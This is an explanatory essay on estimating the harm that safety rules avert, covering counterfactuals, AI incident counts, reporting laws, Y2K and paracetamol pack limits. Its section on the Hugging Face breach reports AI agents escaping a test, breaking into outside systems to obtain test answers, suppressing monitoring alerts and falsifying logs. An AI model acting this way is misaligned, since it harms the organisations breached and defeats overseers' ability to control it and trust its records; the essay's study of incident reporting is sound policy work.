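# How to measure the harm that AI safety rules prevent

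## What it means to say a rule prevented harm

Governments have long applied safety rules to medicines, chemicals, cars and household products, and since 2025 the European Union and several US states have extended them to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These rules cost money to follow and enforce, so it is reasonable to ask how many injuries, losses and accidents they prevent. Hospitals, police and insurers record only the injuries that occur, so anyone who wants to know what a rule achieved has to estimate the injuries that would have occurred under a different law.

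### Averted harm

Let H0 be the harm that would have occurred over some period without the rule, everything else being the same, and let H1 be the harm that occurred with it. The harm that the rule averted is the difference:

averted harm = H0 − H1

A positive result means the rule prevented harm, and a negative result means it added harm. Evaluators use the term "counterfactual" for the situation that H0 describes.

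Suppose a state requires companies to test the AI tools that help doctors write prescriptions. In the year after the rule takes effect, errors by these tools injure 784 patients. Without the rule they would have injured 1,000, so the rule averted 216 injuries. Officials know only the 784. If they compare it with the 700 injuries of the year before, when fewer doctors used the tools, they will conclude that harm rose by 84 under the rule. If 750 patients would have been injured without the rule, the rule would have caused 34 more injuries, but the hospital records would be the same.

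Better records would not supply the missing number. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The same unit (a patient, a factory, a state) cannot both receive a treatment and go without it, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. We can record the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the child would have earned on the standard course.

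Researchers get around this problem by estimating H0 from other data. They may assume that conditions have stayed the same and use the unit's own earlier record, or they may compare averages across many units, some with the treatment and some without. Holland stressed that both methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The assumption of stable conditions is questionable for AI, since both the systems and how much people use them change a great deal within a year.

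Analysts also need to specify the counterfactual. "Without the rule" might mean no law at all, a weaker law, or the voluntary promises companies would have made instead. Each gives a different H0, so two analysts can agree on every recorded injury and still disagree about averted harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, advises reviewers of regulations to compare observed impacts with "how things would have turned out otherwise", and to consider other policy instruments as well as no further intervention.

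### From an obligation to an injury that does not happen

A rule reduces harm only through what people do because of it. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, described the route for environmental law: a policy changes the behaviour of businesses or individuals, and the changed behaviour then improves the environment or public health. For a safety obligation it helps to divide the route more finely. A legislature imposes a duty on certain firms, the firms comply, compliance changes their practice, the new practice makes the product less hazardous, and fewer people come to harm. In the prescription example, the 216 averted injuries might arise like this (all the figures are invented):

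| Link | Assumption | Injuries the rule can still prevent, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The rule covers the tools behind 90% of the injuries | 900 |
| Compliance | Firms behind 80% of those injuries comply | 720 |
| Practice | Half of that harm comes from firms that would not have tested anyway | 360 |
| Hazard | Testing removes 75% of the dangerous errors | 270 |
| Harm | Doctors check less once errors are rarer, so injuries fall only 80% as much as errors | 216 |

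None of these assumptions is especially pessimistic, yet the rule averts only a little more than a fifth of the harm. If only a tenth of the harm in the third row comes from firms that would not have tested without the rule, the 360 becomes 72, and the final figure drops from 216 to about 43. Stricter enforcement that raised compliance from 80% to 100% would then increase the total only from 43 to 54. Because the shares multiply, a single share of 10% caps the whole estimate at 100 injuries, however high the other shares are.

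A study of one link can therefore badly mislead someone who reads it as an estimate of the whole chain. Even if a laboratory trial proves that testing removes 75% of dangerous errors, applying that percentage directly to the 1,000 injuries gives 750 averted, more than three times the true number. The shares also have to be shares of harm, not of firms. If the companies that ignore the rule have the worst tools, 80% of firms may comply while most of the danger remains.

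### Compliance, effectiveness and additionality

Arguments about safety rules often conflate three questions: whether firms did what the rule demands, whether the safety practice works, and whether firms adopted the practice because of the rule. An inspector can usually determine from documents whether firms complied. Experiments can show whether a practice works, regardless of whether a law requires it. The third question concerns additionality, which is the part of a safety practice that firms would not have adopted without the rule. Additionality is the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on what firms would have done if the rule had not existed.

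Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency placed stricter requirements on counties whose air failed its standards. Sulphur dioxide levels then fell faster in those counties than elsewhere, but most of the improvement would apparently have happened without the stricter requirements. Bennear and Coglianese recount that the economist Michael Greenstone examined nearly twenty years of data, allowed for other differences between the counties, and found that the requirements accounted for only a small decrease, generally too small to distinguish from chance.

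AI safety rules raise the same difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024, all before any US state required one. An official who finds that these companies fully comply today therefore learns little about what the law changed.

The law can still make a difference even if companies change nothing on the day it takes effect. Its effect is the difference between what companies do under it and what they would have done without it. Without the law, a company under commercial pressure might later have weakened or dropped a voluntary framework that it is now required to keep. A company may also have adopted a practice early because it expected the law.

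### The year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute over a harm that did not occur concerns the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the year as 1900. Governments and auditors pressed organisations to find and repair these programs before then. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending at about $100 billion. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gave a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion, based on loose evidence. The date passed with hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. H1 was therefore small, and the argument since has been about the size of H0.

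On one reading, H0 was large and the repairs removed it. The Senate committee judged that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. Thomas, who had led international Y2K services at Deloitte & Touche, listed faults that organisations found by setting their clocks forward. At a Swedish nuclear plant in 1998, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

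Sceptics argue that H0 was never large. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) pointed to places that had repaired little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and surveys had found many small American businesses unready, yet none of them suffered notable breakdowns. No failures in critical systems were reported during 1999 either, although the consultancy Gartner had expected about 35% of failures to occur that year, when many organisations entered their 2000 financial year. Quiggin, who had made the sceptical case in newspapers before the date, concluded that most of the money was wasted and that "fix on failure", meaning repairing systems as they broke, would have been enough for all but a few critical systems.

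Italy is a weaker comparison than it seems. According to figures Thomas quoted, Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Late starters also benefited from earlier work by others, because suppliers had already corrected their products and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few cents. Italy was therefore partly protected by the same effort whose effect the comparison is meant to measure. Quiggin replied that if a country could benefit from others' work so cheaply, perhaps Australia should have done the same. That is a fair point about Australia, but not every country can wait for others to do the repairs first.

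Some of the evidence against the official interpretation comes from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem itself. Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. The committee also admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising".

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of counterfactual. The Senate committee compared the programme with doing nothing, while Quiggin compared it with fixing systems after they failed. In surveys before the rollover, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. This suggests that faults were common and that organisations could usually fix them quickly, which supports Quiggin's position for payrolls and invoices. But fixing systems after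 they fail does not help while a fault goes unnoticed. From January 2000, a pathology system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and Thomas reports that more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected births, too late for a repair to help those families.

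The most likely account is that the Y2K repairs prevented serious harm in a limited number of critical systems and that much of the other spending achieved little. Nobody can quantify either part, and according to Quiggin no government seriously tried to afterwards. Officials could credit any quiet outcome to their programme, while sceptics could cite it as proof of a false alarm. *Y2K*, Quiggin's look back after 25 years, observes that everyone claimed victory and hardly anyone has changed their mind since.

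### The AI obligations in question

Several sets of AI obligations are in force or about to start. Three are US state laws on "frontier" models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under this law, companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims.

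New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All frontier developers will have to publish reports on their models and notify the state of critical safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Registration is already open, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

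Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. It goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU AI Act is much broader. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties such as documenting their models and, for the most powerful ones, assessing and reducing severe risks. The European Commission's AI Office has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists that date among those the EU kept when it postponed other parts of the Act this year. The postponed parts concern "high-risk" systems, such as those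 that employers use to select job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of data and allow for human oversight, starting in December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the duties for the stand-alone systems did not change.

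The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Most of the duties in state laws act early in the causal chain. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident makes a model safer only if someone then behaves differently. Part of the intended benefit is even less direct. GovAI describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies, so any harm prevented this way will depend on laws that do not yet exist.

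Overlap between the laws also complicates the counterfactual. A developer that already publishes a framework for California can send much the same document to New York, so New York's framework requirement may prevent almost no harm beyond what SB 53 already prevents. The same would hold for California's requirement if New York had legislated first. Adding these two estimates would give a total near zero, even if the companies would have published no framework without the two laws. When several states impose the same duty, a sounder estimate compares having all of their laws with having none.

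## What AI incident counts can and cannot show

In the prescription example, officials knew that errors by the AI tools had injured 784 patients, but nobody has such a figure for most kinds of AI harm. Volunteers, companies and regulators keep lists of AI incidents, but an event is listed only if it fits the list's definition and someone notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it. H1, the harm that occurred under the rule, is therefore an estimate too. If incident counts differ between two years, the cause may be a change in AI use or in reporting.

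### Three factors in one number

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, distinguish three things that a raw count mixes together: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely people are to observe and report an incident. As a product:

recorded incidents = r × E × d

Here r is the true incident rate, E is exposure (the amount of use that could give rise to harm), and d is the share of incidents that reach the record. A change in any one of them moves the count, as these invented figures for the prescription tools show:

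| Situation | Injuries per 1,000 prescriptions (r) | Prescriptions (E) | Share recorded (d) | Actual injuries | Recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 million | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| The tools become more dangerous | 2 | 1 million | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Doctors use the tools more | 1 | 2 million | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Doctors report more injuries | 1 | 1 million | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
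| A rule halves the danger, and doctors report far more | 0.5 | 1 million | 80% | 500 | 400 |

The recorded number doubles in all four cases. In the last one, the rule has prevented 500 injuries, but an official who looks only at the record would conclude that it had failed.

The share d depends on several steps. If hospital staff notice half of the injuries and report 40% of those, d is 20%. It also varies with severity, since a death is much more likely to reach the record than a wrong dose that does no lasting damage. A rule could therefore prevent thousands of minor injuries and leave the count almost unchanged. Even if every incident reached the record, a plain count would be an incomplete measure of harm because it gives a death and a rash the same weight.

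### Checking the databases against mandatory reports

Two of the main public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit cases, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both depend heavily on news coverage. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. Analysts who count reports instead of incidents mostly measure press interest, because a single dramatic case can produce dozens of articles.

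The database can also make the news. Abraham and colleagues recount that in 2026 a post on its blog described fraud using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) as a default business model. Four days later, a *Guardian* headline said such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". Publicity like this may well prompt people to look for and submit more cases, which would raise d.

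Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a media-based record against a better one. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state's monthly total reached 22.

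The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Because news takes time to appear, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199, and none of the shifted correlations was statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", separately for each source. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

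kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.062 is close to none. A search for abrupt changes in level found five in the collision reports and three in the database, and only two coincided. Shifts that probably reflect the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise and the pandemic's effect on testing appeared only in the collision reports.

These results somewhat exaggerate how poorly the press tracks collisions. The database's series includes Tesla cars, which a human driver supervises, and a few incidents outside California, so the two sources do not cover the same vehicles. Small monthly counts also weaken any correlation. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and newspapers reported a random 8% of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.42. The observed correlation of 0.123 is still far below that,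 and the database could not have shown whether California's roads were becoming safer from one year to the next.

With mileage reports, researchers can also calculate incidents per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents hardly changed, while the number per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues attribute the volume of incidents to growth in driving rather than to any increase in danger. Their evidence for a falling rate is weak. The p-value is 0.274, which means that if the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least this strong more than a quarter of the time. Dividing by miles also doesn't correct for changes in reporting. When the incidents come from press coverage, the rate can fall because journalists lose interest, even if the cars are no safer.

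Late entries also distort recent figures. The average delay in reporting a self-driving incident was 170 days, so the latest months in the database tend to look safer than they were. Someone who compares the six months before a rule with the six months after it may find an improvement that disappears once the missing cases are added. Abraham and colleagues correct for this by estimating from past delays how many recent cases have yet to appear, as health agencies do for late disease reports. The correction has to fit the kind of incident, because delays can be much shorter, with a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021.

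### Finding a measure of use

Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for cars, but no equivalent is accepted for AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little human direction. One candidate is the computing capacity available to run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026.

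Suppose that recorded incidents involving agents doubled over the same year. Because the three factors multiply, their growth multiplies too:

growth in recorded incidents = growth in r × growth in E × growth in d

If the share of incidents that people report (d) stayed constant, the number of incidents per unit of capacity (r) fell by 57% while the count doubled, since 2 / 4.6 is about 0.43. If better reporting had also doubled d, r would have fallen by 78%.

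This apparent improvement depends on the assumption that risky use grew as fast as capacity. If risky use less than doubled, the rate actually rose. For example, if risky use grew only 1.5 times, the rate rose by a third.

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Capacity is the work that all chips could do, including idle ones. Epoch AI attributes much of the increase to newer chips. If agents now use more computation per task, capacity can grow much faster than the number of tasks. Tasks also differ in what can go wrong. An agent that summarises documents may use as much computing power as one that can change a hospital's live computer systems, but a mistake by the second could injure patients.

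A closer equivalent to miles would be the hours agents spend with access to outside computer systems, broken down by type of task and by the safeguards in place. Developers and their customers could supply these figures. California solved this problem for self-driving cars by requiring companies to report mileage as well as collisions.

Without such a duty, researchers have to improvise. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the "stars" that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight popular deepfake programs, with less weight for older stars. They also used Google search data to adjust for public attention. The risk estimated this way rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But users give stars to programs they like or want to bookmark, so stars don't measure how many fakes people made with a program or how many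 they used for fraud. The researchers accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk itself.

### What the law counts as an incident

Mandatory reporting makes incident counts less dependent on journalists, but it covers only the events that a legislature defines as incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. An important difference between these definitions of an incident is whether harm must already have occurred.

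California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As the law stood in mid-2026, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one counted only if it caused death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer could count without an injury, but only if it occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the amendments.

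The San Francisco Public Press noted in 2025 that New York's RAISE Act bill required a report of hacking even when there was only a potential for serious harm, whereas California required one only when physical harm occurred. New York later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so the earlier bill is a better guide to what a broad definition would capture than to the reporting duty that starts in January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the Act's reporting deadline is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

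In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that, according to the European Commission, such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance matters for how many incidents get reported, because a company that expects a report to count against it has a reason to decide that an incident was not serious.

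According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers events that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is wider than California's list because harm to property or rights can be enough. It is also vaguer. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or only loosely described, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

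Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission has drafted guidance on this duty and wants its approach to fit with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. Common definitions would make counts from different countries easier to compare, but each count would still include only the incidents that companies noticed and chose to classify as serious.

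### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports this allegation and Hugging Face's account that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently while trying to obtain the answers to the test.

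California did not require a report on the breach. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation, which would explain the decision. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

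OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this breach reportable but may not cover similar incidents in future. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations has drawn attention to this question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

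So the same breach would add one to an EU count of reported incidents and nothing to California's, entirely because the two definitions differ. A researcher who used these counts to compare the two laws' effects on safety would make California look better because its definition is narrower.

OpenAI's other incidents also make the EU figure look incomplete. In September, independent security researchers revealed that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised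 message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

The complaint in California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public could have known of at most about a third of them. Even the 80 would be a minimum, because it leaves out any incidents OpenAI did not notice. Some activity came to light only months later. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May.

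Detection may also become harder as the systems improve. The complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the July breach, agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. If d falls for this reason, recorded incidents could drop while the danger grows, even if no company deliberately conceals anything.

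OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This does not answer the allegation about disclosure, but it is a fair reason not to rank companies by their incident counts. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than a competitor that has identical agents but does not search its logs.

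GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, says that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would also provide data on precursors, which are events that complete only some of the steps towards a serious accident.

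### When the reporting rule changes the count

If California followed GovAI's recommendation, the number of reported incidents would probably rise even if AI systems behaved as before. Voluntary changes in reporting can have the same effect. According to Euractiv, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster in September 2026 and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models at the same time. Those disclosures added to the public list of incidents whether or not the models' behaviour had changed.

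Drug regulators have tried to measure how much a rule can alter reporting. Since 2013 the EU has put a black triangle on medicines under "additional monitoring" to encourage patients and doctors to report suspected side effects. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) examined reports on 11 active substances for the 12 months before and after each joined the scheme. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far later figures depart from it. They also adjusted for changes in E, here the number of patients taking each medicine.

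None of the medicines showed a significant immediate jump in reports. For two of the five new medicines, reporting then rose gradually, by 10% a month for boceprevir, a hepatitis C drug, and by 13% a month for Xgeva, which treats bone problems in cancer patients. Reporting did not change for Prolia, which has the same active substance as Xgeva but no black triangle. This supports the idea that the triangle caused the increase. Growth of 10% a month, if it lasts a year, roughly triples the number of reports without any change in the medicine.

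The other results do not fit this pattern. Reports fell by 5% a month for natalizumab and rivaroxaban, and by 16% a month for varenicline. These three were added to the scheme because regulators required a further safety study, which often follows public concern about a medicine. Such concern can cause a burst of reports that later subsides, and doctors may stop prescribing the medicine to the patients most at risk. In a related survey, only 37% of people who had reported a side effect of a monitored medicine said that its triangle status had influenced them.

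Segec and colleagues excluded 68 of the 79 eligible substances because they had too few reports, so the remaining 11 may not be typical. Their results give no standard correction for evaluators to apply to AI. A new reporting duty might raise d slowly, or hardly at all, and publicity about the incidents that led to the duty might affect d more than the duty itself. Segec and colleagues also left out many new medicines that had joined the scheme without a year of earlier data. AI models released after a reporting law takes effect will also lack earlier data.

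Changes in a definition are easier to account for because their date and content are public. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles. The agency narrowed this requirement in June 2025. For example, companies no longer have to report a crash of a driver-assisted car merely because one of the vehicles had to be towed. A drop in reports after that date would therefore not show that the cars had become safer.

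Analysts can repair such a series by counting, in both periods, only the crashes that meet both the old and the new definition. To do this, they need reports that record why each crash qualified. The same method would work if a state widened its definition of an AI incident, but the comparison would leave out the newly covered incidents. If California extended SB 53 to cover events like the breach of Hugging Face, for example, analysts could not include those events in a comparison with earlier years.

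## Comparing harm before and after a rule

The simplest way to estimate the harm that would have occurred without a rule is to assume that harm would have stayed at its earlier level. In the prescription example, that assumption made a rule that averted 216 injuries appear to have added 84, because more doctors were using the tools. An interrupted time series instead assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Segec and colleagues applied this method to reports of side effects. When the outcome is deaths or injuries, the method estimates the harm averted.

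### Projecting the earlier trend

The usual version fits one straight line to the outcomes before the rule and another to the outcomes after it. A single equation describes both lines:

Y = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × rule + β3 × time since rule + e

Y is the outcome in one month, quarter or year. The variable "rule" is 0 before the rule starts and 1 afterwards, while "time since rule" is 0 until the rule starts and then counts up. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the trend before the rule, β2 is the step when the rule starts, and β3 is the change in trend from then on. The last term, e, covers everything the other terms don't.

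To estimate the counterfactual, the analyst carries the first line forward as if nothing had happened. The gap between this projection and the second line is the averted harm in one period:

averted harm = −(β2 + β3 × time since rule)

The total is the sum of the gaps over all the periods. If Y is a rate, such as deaths per million people, the analyst first multiplies each gap by the exposure.

A warning about mirabegron, a drug for overactive bladder, shows how the terms work. In September 2015, European regulators sent doctors a letter saying that patients with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure should not take it. Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues (2018), in *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, tracked mirabegron's share of overactive bladder prescriptions at 7,408 practices. The share was 8.30% when the letter went out and had been growing by 0.294 percentage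 points a month. The step was close to zero, but monthly growth fell by 0.036 points. After 18 months, the old trend would have taken the share to about 13.6%, whereas the new trend puts it at 12.9%. The letter therefore seems to have lowered the share by about 0.7 points. Someone who compared only the 8.30% and 12.9% shares would see an increase of more than half and might think the letter had backfired.

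The opposite mistake can happen when harm was already falling before the rule, because a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole decline to the regulator. Moriarty and colleagues, citing earlier reviews of drug-safety actions, report that studies with stronger designs tended to find smaller or more mixed effects. A large effect from a simple comparison therefore deserves some suspicion.

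Another complication is autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring points in a series to resemble each other. An economic slump that raises deaths one year will probably raise them the next year too, so twelve annual figures usually contain less information than twelve independent ones. Ordinary regression treats the figures as independent and so tends to overstate certainty. One correction is to fit the model, calculate each year's residual (the difference between the observed value and the line), and fit the model again with the previous year's residual as an extra term. If deaths were above the line last year, the new model predicts that they will be somewhat above it this year as well. The correction makes the p-value more accurate, but it doesn't fix a projection that was wrong to begin with.

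### Two verdicts on smaller paracetamol packs

In September 1998, the UK limited packs of paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the United States) to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Many overdoses were impulsive and involved tablets people already had at home, so the government expected smaller packs to save lives. Two teams later used interrupted time series analysis to study deaths in England and Wales. Both found a substantial fall, but they disagreed about whether the rule had caused it.

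*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) projected the trend in deaths from 1993 to September 1998 forward to the end of 2009. Its main count covered suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in which paracetamol was the only drug. On average, there were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than projected (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a reduction of 43%. Over 45 quarters, that makes 765 deaths averted, with a confidence interval of roughly 400 to 1,100.

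This estimate takes a trend from less than six years of data and projects it over more than eleven years. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes a more cautious calculation, which assumes that deaths would not have increased without the rule and gives a reduction of 36%. The result therefore does not depend heavily on projecting a rise in deaths. But neither calculation allows for the possibility that deaths would have fallen without the rule.

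Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) were mainly concerned with that possibility in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*. They used annual death rates from 1993 to 2004 and included deaths that also involved other drugs. After correcting for autocorrelation, they found a step fall of 2.69 deaths per million (p = 0.003) and no significant change in slope. The rate before the rule was 8 to 9 per million, so it fell by about a third.

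Morgan and colleagues then checked whether other kinds of death had fallen at the same time. For each year, they divided the death rate from another cause by the rate from paracetamol, and fitted the two-line model to this ratio. If the rule had reduced paracetamol deaths alone, the ratio would have jumped in 1999 because its denominator had shrunk. For aspirin and antidepressants, it did not jump significantly. They concluded there was little evidence that the rule had reduced deaths beyond a wider decline.

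Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied with a separate explanation for each comparison:

| Comparison | Did paracetamol deaths drop more in 1999? | Buckley and Gunnell's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | No significant difference | The rule limited aspirin packs too |
| Antidepressants | No significant difference | Doctors were switching to less toxic antidepressants |
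| Compounds of paracetamol with other drugs | Yes, but compound deaths then declined faster | Some of these people had also taken ordinary paracetamol |
| Suicides not involving drugs | Yes | Catalytic converters had made car exhaust less poisonous |

The rule restricted aspirin packs as well as paracetamol packs. If smaller packs save lives, deaths from both drugs should fall, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths cannot count against the rule. Morgan and colleagues acknowledged that the restriction on aspirin might explain the similar trends. The aspirin series is also small, with 457 deaths in twelve years.

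Antidepressants are a more serious challenge because the rule did not affect them. A gradual change in prescribing could explain a steady decline in antidepressant deaths, but it less naturally explains a drop at about the same time as the one in paracetamol deaths. Buckley and Gunnell pointed out that failing to find a significant difference does not prove there was none. Morgan and colleagues maintained that their confidence intervals were narrow enough to reveal even a fairly small difference. That seems overconfident, because they had to estimate five quantities from only twelve annual figures.

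Morgan and colleagues' result for suicides not involving drugs favours the rule. The ratio of these suicides to paracetamol deaths jumped significantly (p = 0.025), which the researchers attributed to the fall in paracetamol deaths. Yet their conclusion lists these suicides among the deaths that had fallen about as much as paracetamol deaths.

### How much of the fall belongs to the rule?

Hawton's team used 68 quarterly figures, compared with 12 annual ones for Morgan's, and followed deaths for five more years. But a longer follow-up leaves more time for other causes to affect the number of deaths. Over the period, hospitals improved their treatment of paracetamol poisoning, and suicides by all methods declined. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, though without a sudden change in 1998.

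The estimate barely changed when the team adjusted for deaths from other drugs in the regression, but a cruder adjustment changes it a great deal. If 765 fewer deaths amounted to a 43% reduction, the projection without the rule was about 1,780 deaths. If paracetamol deaths would also have fallen by 25% without the rule, the projection drops to about 1,335 and the number of deaths averted to about 320. Nobody can confirm that paracetamol deaths would have fallen at the same rate as deaths from other drugs, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the counterfactual.

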